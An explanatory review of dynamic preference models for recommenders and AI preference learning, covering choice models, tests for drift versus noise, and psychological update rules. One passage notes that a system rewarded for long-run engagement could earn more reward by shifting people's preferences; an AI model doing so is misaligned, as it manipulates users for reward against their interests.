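# Psychologically grounded models of preferences that change with experience

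## What a dynamic preference model is and why a fixed one fails

A preference model is a mathematical description of what a person likes, precise enough to predict their ratings and choices. Economists use such models to forecast demand, streaming services use them to decide which song or film to offer next, and AI developers use them to train chatbots to give answers people prefer. Most of these models treat each person's preferences as fixed. A dynamic preference model adds a rule for how the preferences change. Some modellers base that rule on findings from experimental psychology, such as the finding that people tend to like a thing more after encountering it often. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for building such models for recommender systems, the software that picks what a user sees next.

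### Utility, states and choices

The basic quantity is utility, a number for how much a person likes an option. Storing a separate number for every user and every film would be hopeless, so recommender systems compress. An item vector is a short list of numbers that describes an option, say (1, 0.5) for a film with a lot of action and some romance. The preference state is a list of the same length that describes the person, say (0.8, −0.2) for someone who likes action and mildly dislikes romance. Multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up, and the utility comes out as 0.8 × 1 + (−0.2) × 0.5 = 0.7. Curmei and colleagues use exactly this linear form for ratings:

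rating = preference state · item vector + noise

The noise term covers variation in a person's answers while their preference state stays the same. Nobody observes that state directly, so analysts infer it from ratings or clicks.

Often the data are choices and not ratings. The usual bridge from utilities to choices is the logistic rule, also known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

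If A and B have equal utility, the person picks A half the time. The probability of picking A is 0.8 if A's utility is higher by 1.386, and 0.2 if B's is higher by the same amount. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this is the same model as the economist's binary logit, and that developers of language models fit it as economists do, by finding the utilities that make the observed choices most probable.

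The formula uses only the difference between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility changes no probabilities. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a model trained on comparisons as a proxy and not an absolute measuring device. The units of utility are also arbitrary. Many versions of the formula multiply the difference by a number that sets how sharply choices follow utilities, and doubling that number while halving every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a person with strong likings and erratic answers from one with mild likings and careful answers.

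### Adding a rule for change

In a static preference model the state at the next moment equals the state now, and all variation in choices is noise or context. A dynamic preference model has an update rule:

next state = current state + f(history)

The history consists of everything the person has encountered so far and the states they have passed through, and f may contain a random part. Setting f to zero gives the static model.

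*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example about boredom. A service shows videos of varying quality. At each step, the viewer's watch time is the video's quality multiplied by the viewer's attention span. The attention span then halves and grows by the quality of that video. If the viewer has long been shown videos of quality 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. When the quality drops to 0.5, watch time falls to 1, then 0.75, then 0.625, and gradually approaches 0.5. A viewer used to quality 1 therefore initially watches a video of quality 0.5 for twice as long as a viewer used to quality 0.5 does. A static model can predict only one typical watch time for that quality, so it treats the remaining variation as noise.

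States can move for different reasons, and it pays to keep three of them apart.

Drift is change in preferences that would have happened whatever the person had watched, bought or eaten. Ageing is a clear example. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people reorganise what they care about as their roles and time horizons change. Some recommender models include only drift. In Dynamic Poisson Factorization, which Curmei and colleagues cite, each user's state follows a random walk that does not depend on what the system recommends.

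An experiment could distinguish preference changes caused by experience from other changes, because the same person would have ended up with different preferences if they had had different experiences.

When the learning system causes the change, a person's preferences still change through experience, but the system selects that experience using its estimates of those preferences. The psychological process may be the same as in the previous case, but the data differ because what the person saw depends on the system's earlier estimates.

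### What a pooled estimate hides

Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between A and B, picking A with probability 0.8 in the first half of the record and 0.2 in the second. The utility gap between A and B changes from +1.386 to −1.386. Over the whole record, the person chooses A and B equally often, so a static model fitted to all the data estimates a gap of zero, meaning indifference, and predicts A with probability 0.5. Both estimates are wrong for each half.

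Log loss measures the error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, averaged over all choices. A lower average is better.

| Model | P(A), first half | P(A), second half | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, fitted to everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Static, fitted to the first half only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.916 |
| Follows the change | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.500 |

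The loss of 0.500 that remains in the last row comes from noise in the person's choices, which no model can remove. The middle row represents a system that learned a person's taste some time ago and has acted on it ever since. Its loss is fine in the first half but 1.332 in the second, far worse than a coin toss, because it still makes confident predictions based on the person's old preferences.

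More data do not correct the pooled model. With 200 choices split as above, the record is about 5 × 10¹⁶ times as probable under the model that follows the change as under the pooled one. With 20,000 choices, the pooled estimate would still be 0.5, only with less uncertainty. A routine check can also miss the problem. If an analyst sets aside a random tenth of the choices as a test set, the person picks A in about half of those too, so the static model looks perfectly calibrated. The problem is visible only in the order of the choices. Curmei and colleagues suggest that the static assumption may be one reason why tests on stored data are such poor predictors of how a recommender performs once it is running.

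Time order also separates a person whose preference changes from a group with fixed but differing preferences and the same totals. Suppose half of a group picks A with probability 0.8, the other half picks it with probability 0.2, and nobody ever changes. The pooled probability is again 0.5, so a record without names and dates cannot show whether one person changed or two people differed. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) recounts a general result that a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to such a mixture converges, even with unlimited data, to a Borda-type ranking, which scores options by how often they beat the others, and not to the average of people's utilities.

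Designers still usually treat preferences as fixed. Dean and colleagues point out that the standard architecture of large recommenders learns one vector per viewer and one per item, and implicitly treats both as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes the same observation about the methods developers use to fit AI systems to human preferences. Benchmarks have barely begun to test for changing preferences. *UserToolBench* (2026), which measures how well language models infer a user's preferences from past interactions, uses stable profiles for its main test and adds a trial set of only 10 profiles whose preferences change. On that set, the best of three models got the whole sequence of actions right 48.57% of the time. The set is small and leaves out most of the hard cases, such as conflicting preferences, so the result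 shows little more than that models do not yet routinely follow a user's latest preference.

### When the system produces the drift

The table gives no cause for the change in preferences. A deployed recommender may cause such a change through its own output, and the static model then fails in a more problematic way.

Consider a hypothetical listener who starts out indifferent between two styles of music, A and B, so the probability of picking A is 0.5. By luck the first few clicks favour A, and the system begins to recommend mostly A. Suppose that each week of this raises A's utility relative to B's by 0.2. By the eighth week the gap is 1.4 and the probability of picking A is 0.80. A static model that pools the eight weeks estimates the probability at 0.66. The listener picks A less often than that early on and more often later, but the model can only treat the difference as noise. Meanwhile,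 the rising estimate leads the system to recommend A even more.

The static model's estimate of 0.66 is too low for the eighth week, but it is further off for what would have happened under different recommendations. If the early clicks had favored B and the system had recommended it, the same listener would now pick A with probability 0.20. The static model would still give 0.66, because it doesn't link the listener's taste to what the listener has heard. For the same reason, its designers would conclude that the listener had been a fan of A all along.

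Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a loop like this for systems that generate content. In each round, the model produces several candidates, a user picks one by a many-option version of the logistic rule, the developers retrain the model on the picks, and the user's preferences move some way towards the average of what the retrained model produces. If the training data consist only of these picks, and an item starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the user's taste, the model ends up producing only that item and the user's preferences settle on its features. With enough fixed outside data in every round, the system settles in the same state wherever it began. These theorems assume, without testing, that people's preferences move towards the average of what they see, and they also assume a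 speed for this movement.

The loop can happen without anyone intending it. If designers reward a system for long-run engagement, it may also earn more reward by changing people's preferences, but the drift above would occur without that reward.

### The objection that tastes do not change

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, a well-known economics paper, Stigler and Becker (1977) reject this whole description. They proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". On their account, people's experience and skill in consumption change instead, and this changes how much time and money they need to enjoy things.

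Stigler and Becker's leading example is music. People want appreciation, which they produce from listening time and "consumption capital", the trained ear that comes from earlier listening and education. As this capital grows, appreciation takes less time to produce, so people consume more of it even though their tastes have not changed. With heroin, each use instead depletes the capital from which the user produces euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more heroin. A user who is unwilling to give up much euphoria therefore takes more heroin but gets less euphoria. Advertising also fits the model, because it changes what people believe they get from a product, and hence the price of what they want from it.

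Stigler and Becker defended the assumption of stable tastes on methodological grounds and did not claim to have proved it. They argued that an economist who can explain any failed prediction by saying that tastes changed has "endless degrees of freedom", whereas prices and incomes obey known constraints. They drew testable predictions from their model, for instance that a tax should greatly reduce the use of a beneficially addictive good but only slightly reduce the use of a harmful one. They admitted that they could not explain why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

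Fixed and dynamic models disagree about behaviour less than they seem to. Any dynamic model in which utility is the preference state times the item vector can be rewritten as a fixed one by renaming the state "accumulated experience" and defining a single function, the same for everybody and for all time, that takes an item and a stock of experience and returns a utility. If the stock starts at the same value, changes by the same rule and enters the utility gaps in the same way, the two models give the same probability to every choice after every possible history, so no amount of choice data can tell them apart. Stigler and Becker partly concede this when they write that they have partly translated unstable tastes into variables of household production. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for AI systems. Once someone has fixed how to score a whole course of events, a problem with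 changing preferences becomes an ordinary one with fixed preferences, provided that the description of the current situation may include the entire past. This condition has a serious drawback, since a model that may depend on the entire past in any way does not rule out any behaviour.

Predictions do differ when modellers add different assumptions about foresight. Stigler and Becker's consumer plans ahead and uses less heroin when young because it will reduce later euphoria. The simulated users of Curmei and colleagues react to each recommendation without planning ahead. But a model with changing tastes can also include foresight, since a person might foresee a change of taste and steer towards it or away from it. Evidence of planning would therefore count against short-sighted models, but not against the idea that tastes change.

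The choice between fixed and changing preferences also matters for judging whether a person is better off. Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, points out that economists use tastes both to explain choices and to judge outcomes. Two models can explain the same choices but judge the outcomes differently. A fixed utility function provides a single standard, so Stigler and Becker conclude that a heroin user who correctly foresaw the consequences has more utility than if someone had prevented the use. If the drug instead changed what the person wants, there are at least two standards, the earlier preferences and the later ones, and they may give different judgments of the same life. Carroll and colleagues argue that including the preference state in a richer fixed function does not settle which standard counts. Scoring each moment by the person's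 preferences at that moment is also a moral decision, even though it looks neutral, and it favours whatever makes people easier to please. It is also not always clear what counts as a change in taste. Most people would say that someone who refuses a second breakfast still has the same taste for breakfast.

For prediction, then, a modeller can use "preference state" as a convenient name without settling what such states really are. The objection about degrees of freedom is harder to dismiss, because it applies fully to a dynamic model with an unconstrained update rule.

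### Where psychology comes in

The procedure of Curmei and colleagues can serve as an answer to that complaint. It has four steps:

1. State a psychological effect and review the evidence for it.
2. Formalise the effect as an update rule inside a model of the recommender and its user.
3. Derive testable predictions from the rule, by mathematics, simulation or both.
4. Test the predictions on data from a working recommender, either historical records or experiments.

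The modeller uses the results of steps 3 and 4 to revisit step 2. Curmei and colleagues did the first three steps for mere exposure (liking what is familiar), operant conditioning (moving towards what was better than expected) and hedonic adaptation (returning to a baseline). They did not do the fourth, and they explicitly do not claim that their equations will fit recommender data well.

Psychology is meant, first of all, to narrow the set of admissible rules for how preferences change. Suppose the preference state and the item vector have eight entries each, as in some of Curmei and colleagues' simulations. A general linear rule, in which each entry of the next state may depend on every entry of the current state and of the item just seen, has 128 coefficients per person. Few people click on enough items to estimate them all. A mere-exposure rule, in which the state moves a fixed fraction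 of the way towards the item just seen, has only one. Researchers can also reject a rule as psychologically implausible before fitting it to data. Curmei and colleagues object to an earlier model of repeated recommendation because its users' interest in a topic grows without limit, unlike that of real people.

A causal rule for how preferences change can also predict what users would want in circumstances the data do not yet cover. An algorithm can track changing preferences well without such a rule. *PREFER* (2026), on personalised summaries of product reviews, proves an error bound for a learner that follows any sequence of changing preferences, whatever causes the changes. That generality is useful for tracking, but it provides no way to predict what the same user would want after a month of different recommendations. A causal rule may also indicate when an effect should be stronger or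 weaker. For example, Curmei and colleagues discuss a music model whose designers updated each user's state by a moving average, with no psychology in mind, and show that the equation is the mere-exposure rule. Experiments have found that mere exposure has a weaker effect when the presentation draws attention to itself. A designer who interprets the equation as mere exposure therefore has reason to expect background songs to shift taste more than songs the listener attends to, and can test this.

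Borrowing from psychology in this way works only as well as the laboratory setting matches the application. Much of the mere-exposure research used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who could not read them. The match is weaker still for operant conditioning, because the behaviourists who established it described what animals and people do and declined to speak of preferences. Curmei and colleagues therefore had to add the assumption that reinforcement changes liking as well as behaviour. A one-parameter rule with the wrong mechanism will still fit some data, but it will extrapolate wrongly to the cases the modeller wanted a theory for.

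## Establishing that preferences have changed

Before using an update rule to explain a change in preferences, researchers need to show that preferences changed. A changed answer is weak evidence of that. The person may have been nearly indifferent and picked at random. The data may mix people with different but fixed tastes, whose choices together look like a habit. Or the analyst may have unknowingly selected only the cases in which the second measurement was bound to differ from the first. Each possibility has its own check, and most of the checks need to be planned before data collection.

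### Telling noise from drift

Someone whose preference state never changes might pick A over B with probability 0.9, departing from their usual answer 10% of the time. The probability that two of their answers differ, either A then B or B then A, is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. So 18% of people could switch answers between two rounds of a survey even if nobody's preferences had changed. A reader therefore has to know whether a study reports how often people depart from their usual answer or how often two of their answers differ.

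Asking the same question twice in one session and twice more in a later session can separate a change in preference from noise in the answers, because the preference has little time to change within a session. Suppose the person picks option A with probability p₁ in the first session and p₂ in the second. Two answers from the same session differ with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is that session's probability. Two answers from different sessions differ with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting the average of the two within-session rates from the between-session rate leaves (p₁ − p₂)², the square of the change in the choice probability. If that probability has not changed, the result is zero, however noisy the answers are.

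| P(A), session 1 | P(A), session 2 | Answers differ within a session | Answers differ between sessions | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 25% | 26% | 1 point |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 33% | 42% | 9 points |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 18% | 82% | 64 points |

Small changes are very hard to detect because of the square. In the second row, the one-point excess would reach twice its standard error only with about 15,000 independent pairs of answers of each kind. If everybody moves the same way, the change is much easier to detect by comparing the share who pick A in each session, because a change of 0.1 shifts that share by 0.1. That comparison misses people who move in opposite directions. People who remember the answer they gave twenty minutes ago may also repeat it to be consistent. The within-session rate then understates the noise and makes a stable person look as if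 they had drifted.

### Repeated judgments about kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a survey with a design close to this. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients, described by eight features such as years of life gained, number of dependents and time on the waiting list, and chose which patient should get the one available kidney. There were five sessions, about two days apart, with 60 pairs in each. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the positions of the features and the two patients shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

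Keswani and colleagues report "response instability", the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that differ from that person's most frequent answer. It averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair. Someone with stable preferences who picks A with probability 0.9 would score 10%. The measure pools repeats within a session with repeats across sessions, though the design would have allowed comparing them, so it mixes noise and drift in unknown proportions. The score also depends on how many times a person answered, because the most frequent answer is picked out afterwards. A person who tossed a coin every time would score about 34% after three sessions and 38% after five.

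People were less stable on pairs that were hard for them, meaning pairs whose two patients scored nearly equally under the feature weights fitted to that person's other answers. Keswani and colleagues take this, along with similar links to the complexity of a person's decisions and the time they took, as a sign that instability is more than random noise. The link to difficulty does not support that conclusion, because under the logistic rule even a person with a fixed preference state answers least consistently when two utilities are close. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller kidney study, found the same pattern. Its 52 participants judged repeated pairs in up to ten sessions, and they departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time on contested pairs but at most 1% of the time on easy ones.

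The repeated pairs make up only a fraction of the questions, so to use the rest, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They then measured how often a person's models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs, correcting for chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. This is better evidence of drift than the response instability, because constant noise would make two models disagree equally whether the sessions were two days apart or eight. But the correlation is weak, and it pools all people and all pairs of sessions. Some of it could come from people who took long breaks and were less consistent to begin with. Comparing short and long gaps within the same person would rule that out.

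Unlike its decline, the level of agreement is hard to interpret without a benchmark. Boerstler and colleagues built one by applying a perfectly consistent rule to the questions their participants had seen (longest wait first, then most elderly dependents, and so on) and fitting a model to each session of simulated answers. Models from different sessions agreed on only 88–89% of pairs, even though the rule never changed, because the 60 questions in a session were too few to determine the rule. Models fitted to real participants' answers agreed on about 80%, and Boerstler and colleagues took the gap as evidence that people change how they decide. But their simulated answers included no random choices. A real person with fixed weights and some randomness in their choices would also fall short of 88%, so a fair benchmark would need simulated answers as noisy as the real ones.

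One measure in the later study, "model shift", would rise even if people's preferences never changed. Keswani and colleagues estimate how much each feature matters to a person in each session, then add up the squared differences between consecutive sessions, starting from the first. This sum can't fall. If a person's true weights stay fixed but each session's estimate has independent errors, every new session adds about the same positive amount, so the total rises in a roughly straight line. The line is steeper for people who answer more erratically, because their estimates have larger errors. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between model shift and session number in the least stable group, and read it as a sign that these people significantly changed the importance they gave to the features. Erratic people with fixed weights would produce such a correlation too. A better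 measure would be the squared distance between the first session's estimate and each later one, which stays flat if the estimates vary only through noise and grows if the weights drift.

Prediction errors raise a similar difficulty, because they can come from inconsistent answers as well as from changed preferences. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on both kinds of stability, which gave 147 people who were stable on both and 153 who were unstable on both. They trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its error rate was 0.16 higher for the unstable group. The same gap could appear if nobody's preferences changed but people in the stable group gave their usual answer 91% of the time and people in the unstable group 75%, since the lowest possible error rates would then be 0.09 and 0.25.

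A test that keeps the sessions in order is more informative. When the network was trained on one session and predicted the later ones, its errors for the least stable group grew with distance from the training session in three cases out of four. Constant noise would not produce this pattern, but growing tiredness could, because people who answer more and more carelessly become harder to predict even if their preferences stay the same. Running the test backwards would help distinguish tiredness from drifting preferences. A model trained on the last session should predict the first badly if preferences drifted, but well if people only got tired.

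Participants with stable answers came to rely increasingly on the one feature that mattered most to them, a directional change that random noise would not produce. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have worked out what they cared about, or may have been tired and taken a shortcut. They conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, are not enough to determine why an individual changed. The reason also affects whether a system should act on the person's early or late answers.

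### Lasting differences between people

Many data sets record only who chose what and when, with no repeated questions. People in these data sets tend to repeat their last choice, but that alone does not establish that choosing something makes them like it more.

Suppose half the people in a group pick A with probability 0.9 every time, and the other half with probability 0.1, regardless of what they chose before. The share of consecutive pairs in which both choices are A is the average of 0.9² and 0.1², or 0.41. Half of all first choices are A, so A follows A in 0.41 / 0.5 = 82% of cases, but follows B in only 18%, because someone who has just picked A is probably one of the people who usually do.

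Economists call lasting differences in taste between people heterogeneity, and a causal effect of past choices on present ones state dependence. *Identification in Some Discrete Choice Models* (2023) traces the effort to distinguish the two to papers by James Heckman from 1978 and 1981. The usual model includes a constant for each person, which represents their lasting taste, and a term for their previous choice.

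Comparing sequences makes this possible without estimating each person's constant. The four-choice records AABB and ABAB both start with A, end with B and contain two of each. If a person's choices are independent, both records have the same probability, which is 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0081 for either type of person in the example. The two records are therefore equally common in the group, however mixed it is.

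Now suppose that a person's odds of picking A are twice as high right after picking A as right after picking B. After the opening A, the record AABB has an A after A, a B after A and a B after B, while ABAB has a B after A, an A after B and another B after A. When the probability of AABB is divided by that of ABAB, one B after A cancels, leaving the odds of A after A divided by the odds of A after B, which is 2. AABB is therefore twice as likely as ABAB for every person, whatever their lasting taste, and twice as common in the group.

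Marketing researchers face this problem when they study supermarket purchases. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) describes research since the 1990s on why households keep buying the same brand. The earlier studies assumed a particular distribution of lasting tastes across households, and an error in that assumption can be mistaken for an effect of past purchases. The 2021 paper makes no such assumption. Even an accurate estimate of that effect, called state dependence, would not establish that preferences had changed, since it may come from consumption habits or switching costs. For example, a shopper who knows where to find their usual coffee may keep buying it without liking it any more than before.

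An excess of AABB over ABAB sequences rules out a fixed preference with independent noise, but it doesn't show whether the person's choices contributed to the change. If their taste drifts for reasons unrelated to their choices, As and Bs also cluster, and AABB still outnumbers ABAB.

### When the choice selects the result

A subtler version of the problem appeared in the free-choice experiment, which psychologists had used since the 1950s to show that choosing changes preferences. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating typically rises and the rejected item's rating falls. The traditional explanation is that people feel uneasy about what they gave up, and reduce the unease by convincing themselves that they chose well.

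Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010 that when people rate items, choose between two they rated equally, and then rate them again, the ratings would spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are noisy, so two items with the same rating are seldom equally liked, and the choice is evidence of which one the person likes more. Suppose someone rates both items 5, but the person's true values for them are 6 and 4, and the person chooses the better one 80% of the time. If the second ratings are right on average, the chosen item gets an average of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 and the rejected one gets 4.4, a gap of 1.2 points without any change in preferences.

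Their remedy was a control group that rates the items twice before choosing, so the choice can't influence the second rating. In the example, the second ratings of the items that people later choose and reject would again be 1.2 points apart. Only a spread larger than the control group's counts as an effect of choosing. Another remedy is to make the choice uninformative about people's preferences, for instance by letting them believe they picked an item that the experimenter assigned at random.

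In 2021 Enisman and colleagues pooled the studies whose designs avoided this artefact and concluded that choosing does change preferences. The effect therefore seems to exist, although Chen and Risen were right that the classic design could not prove it. A modeller who includes the effect should take its size from the corrected studies, because the artefact accounts for part of the spread in the older ones.

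The same mistake is possible with a recommender's records. Suppose a listener's true liking for each of many songs is 6, but each rating is 5 or 7 with equal probability. If the service replays only the songs rated 7, their second ratings will average 6, a one-point drop that looks just like the listener growing tired of them. To avoid this, the service would have to choose which songs to repeat at random, regardless of their first ratings.

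### The comics experiment

Random assignment addresses selection and, on average, evens out the differences between people. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used it to test the assumption in standard bandit algorithms that each option's average reward stays the same. These algorithms repeatedly pick one of several options and learn from the feedback. The options in the experiment were five newspaper comic series, and the reward was a crowdworker's enjoyment of each comic, rated from 1 to 9.

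The study had 316 valid participants, who each read 50 comics in under half an hour. Most of them chose their own series or got recommendations from an algorithm. To test whether preferences are fixed, the study compared two other groups, who read the same 50 comics, ten from each series, in different orders. The 40 people in the cyclic group read one comic from each series in turn. The 38 in the blocked group read all ten comics of one series before starting the next. If enjoyment depended only on the comic, each series would have the same average rating in both groups, apart from chance differences.

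| Series | All readers | Daily comics readers | Less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | +0.29 | −0.39 | +0.78 |
| Gag | +0.13 | −0.56 | +0.64 |
| Political, conservative | +0.45 | −0.69 | +1.27 |
| Office | +0.05 | −0.65 | +0.55 |
| Political, liberal | +0.57 | −0.66 | +1.48 |

The table gives the average rating in cyclic order minus the average in blocked order. Liu and colleagues count three of the five overall differences (family and both political series) as statistically significant and conclude that preferences changed within half an hour. Daily readers gave higher ratings in the blocked order, and less frequent readers gave higher ratings in the cyclic order.

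A comic's position in the session could explain some of this. In blocked order, readers meet the first series while fresh and the last one after 40 other comics, whereas cyclic order spreads every series over the whole session. If people get bored as the session goes on, blocking therefore raises the ratings of the early series and lowers those of the late ones, even if nobody tires of any particular series. For the last series, a steady loss of 0.03 points per comic would be enough to give a difference of +0.57. Only the overall average, 6.33 in cyclic and 6.03 in blocked order, is free of such position effects, because both groups read the same comics and fill the same 50 positions.

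That difference of 0.30 is small compared with the differences between people. Liu and colleagues give 95% intervals for participants' total scores of 216 to 417 in the cyclic group and 201 to 427 in the blocked group. Intervals this wide must describe the spread of individuals rather than the uncertainty in each group's average. They imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 points in people's average ratings, and so a standard error of about 0.25 for the difference between the groups. A difference of 0.30 could therefore easily be chance.

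The intervals for the single series are much narrower because Liu and colleagues computed them by resampling individual ratings, which treats ten ratings from one person like ratings from ten people. They say they computed their p-values by reshuffling whole participants, which is the right method, but a p-value below 0.001 for the liberal cartoons is surprisingly small given how much people differ.

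People use rating scales differently, so a few generous raters in a small group would shift its ratings of all five series at once. The split by reading habits leaves 17 daily readers in the cyclic group and 16 in the blocked one, with 23 and 22 among the rest, and the five differences do have the same sign within each column. With the same standard deviation of 1.1, the average difference of −0.59 for daily readers is about one and a half standard errors from zero. The average difference of +0.94 for the others is nearly three standard errors from zero, which is hard to dismiss, although Liu and colleagues made the split to understand a result they already had. A repeat of the experiment could have everyone rate the same few comics at the start, then compare each person's later ratings with their own starting level.

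Even a reliable difference between the two orders would show only that ratings depend on what came before. People may tire of a series they have just seen a lot of (satiation), or they may like variety. They may also judge each comic against the previous one, in which case what they mean by a "6" has changed but their liking has not. Liu and colleagues also leave the cause open. A designer of bandit algorithms may only need to know that rewards are not fixed, but a modeller who has to write down an update rule needs to know which of these processes is responsible.

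### Choices that reveal a preference and choices that alter it

Even if noise, lasting differences and selection have been ruled out and preferences do change, past choices may predict later ones for two reasons. The choices may reveal a preference that was changing on its own, or they may have changed the preference.

*Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) analyses economists' general model of the first case, the dynamic random utility model. Each person's utilities follow a random process over time, and the person picks the best available option at each moment. The person knows their current utilities, but the analyst doesn't. The paper gives voting as an example. Someone who voted Republican in 2016 is more likely to do so in 2020 than someone who voted Democrat, even if casting the first vote had no effect on their preferences, because political preferences persist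 and the earlier vote is a clue to them.

This model can account for a lot of apparent change in preferences. *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which people draw a new utility function in each period, with any correlation over time and any differences between people. In the paper's application, a fixed utility function could not explain the population's choices, but the dynamic model could, without any effect of past consumption. The failure of a fixed model therefore does not establish that experience changed anyone's preferences.

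The most direct way to tell whether a choice reveals a preference or alters it is to assign the first option at random. In the earlier population, where half the people pick A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, we could randomly split everyone into two equal groups, give one group only A in the first round and the other only B, then let everyone choose freely in the second. What people got in the first round would then be unrelated to their existing preferences. If preferences don't respond to experience, 50% of each group will pick A in the second round, even if tastes have drifted. If 60% pick A after being given A, and 40% after being given B, the experience altered their choices. When the same population chose freely in both rounds, 82% of those who picked A first picked it again, which would have been a very misleading estimate of that effect.

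The difference may also be detectable without forcing anyone, if there is enough variation in what people can choose from. *Consumption Dependent Random Utility* (Turansick) derives conditions on choice data that distinguish preferences that depend on past consumption from what the paper calls state dependence (in a different sense from Heckman's), and provides a test for real data. It also shows that the data can't distinguish people who ignore the effect of today's consumption on their future tastes from people who plan for it, if the overall share of people who choose each option in a period doesn't depend on what was on offer in other periods. This result bears on the dispute with Stigler and Becker about foresight. *Intertemporal Aggregation of Choice Data with Consumption Dependent Preferences* (Turansick, 2023) shows that a standard random utility model gives biased estimates when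 past consumption affects preferences.

*Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, 2026) models a person whose hidden preference state moves continuously and randomly. An observer infers a probability distribution for that state from a public record, such as purchases. In dynamic random utility models, this distribution doesn't affect the person. In Pramanik's model it does, either by changing how much they enjoy each option now or by changing how their preference state moves from then on. If this feedback affects choices, past choices do more than reveal preferences, and the paper proves that no dynamic random utility model can reproduce the resulting behaviour.

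The proofs assume that the equations are smooth, so that a small change in the state or in the inferred distribution has only a small effect on how preferences change, and that ties between options have probability zero. To get from feedback in the equations to feedback in behaviour, Pramanik also assumes that any two different distributions of preferences would lead to different choices from at least one set of options. None of these assumptions is outlandish for a theoretical paper. The definition of feedback is a bigger problem for anyone working with data. Feedback is present if choices would differ when the inferred distribution was different but the actual distribution of preferences stayed the same. In the model, the two distributions are always equal along the path that an analyst observes, so an ordinary record of choices never contains this comparison.

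The theorem also covers a narrower kind of change than its wording suggests, because the feedback has to pass through what an observer would infer. In the special case that Pramanik classifies as dynamic random utility, the preference state may still respond directly to the public record, which may be a person's purchase history. Someone who comes to like a brand simply by buying it would therefore count as "revealing" a preference, even though their purchases changed their taste. In the paper's own example of feedback, investors' attitudes respond to the market sentiment that everyone infers from the trading.

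A recommender resembles that example because it acts on what it infers about a user. A service could produce the missing comparison by taking users with similar histories and giving a random subset of them recommendations based on a different inferred taste. Later, it could let both groups choose freely from the same list.

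## Modelling exposure, reinforcement and return to a baseline

Once an experiment has shown that experience changes people's preferences, a modeller still has to decide how to represent the change. Curmei and colleagues illustrate three possibilities with Alice, a user who dislikes sports but keeps getting sports videos. If her preferences follow mere exposure, she gradually comes to like sports. If they follow operant conditioning, the outcome depends on what she is used to. She likes sports even less if the videos disappoint her, but starts to enjoy them if they beat her low expectations. If her preferences follow hedonic adaptation, she returns to her usual dislike of sports whatever the recommender shows her.

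Each possibility can be written as a one-line update rule. In the rules below, p is the preference state, v is the vector of the item just shown, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the state moves. Each rule has its own g.

### Mere exposure

Zajonc (1965), in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure to a thing is enough to make people like it more. By "mere" exposure he meant only that the person can perceive the thing. In the 1968 monograph of the same title, he compared how often words with good and bad meanings occur. For example, "better" occurs five times as often as "worse", and "fresh" twelve times as often as "stale". Such ratios are weak evidence, because people may talk more about what they already like. The experiments are more convincing, because Zajonc controlled how often people saw each nonsense word or symbol, and people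 gave more favourable meanings to the ones they had seen more. The best-known illustration is a single case, in which a student attended a course inside a black bag and classmates went from hostile to friendly.

Liking may not keep rising with exposure. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, pooled 268 curves from 81 articles and found that the typical curve is an inverted U. This held for all visual stimuli but not for sounds, so a modeller should not assume that thumbnails and songs follow the same curve. They inferred the shape from a positive slope combined with a negative quadratic term. A curve that rises and then levels off can produce the same signs, so a modeller should also check whether the peak falls within the range of exposures that people had.

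The effect also varies with the item. In *The Mere Exposure Effect in the Domain of Haptics*, Jakesch and Carbon (2012) cite earlier research in which simple stimuli mostly became less pleasant with familiarity, while complex ones did not. *Ex2Vec* (2023), a mere-exposure model from the music-streaming service Deezer, uses such variation to characterise both listeners and songs.

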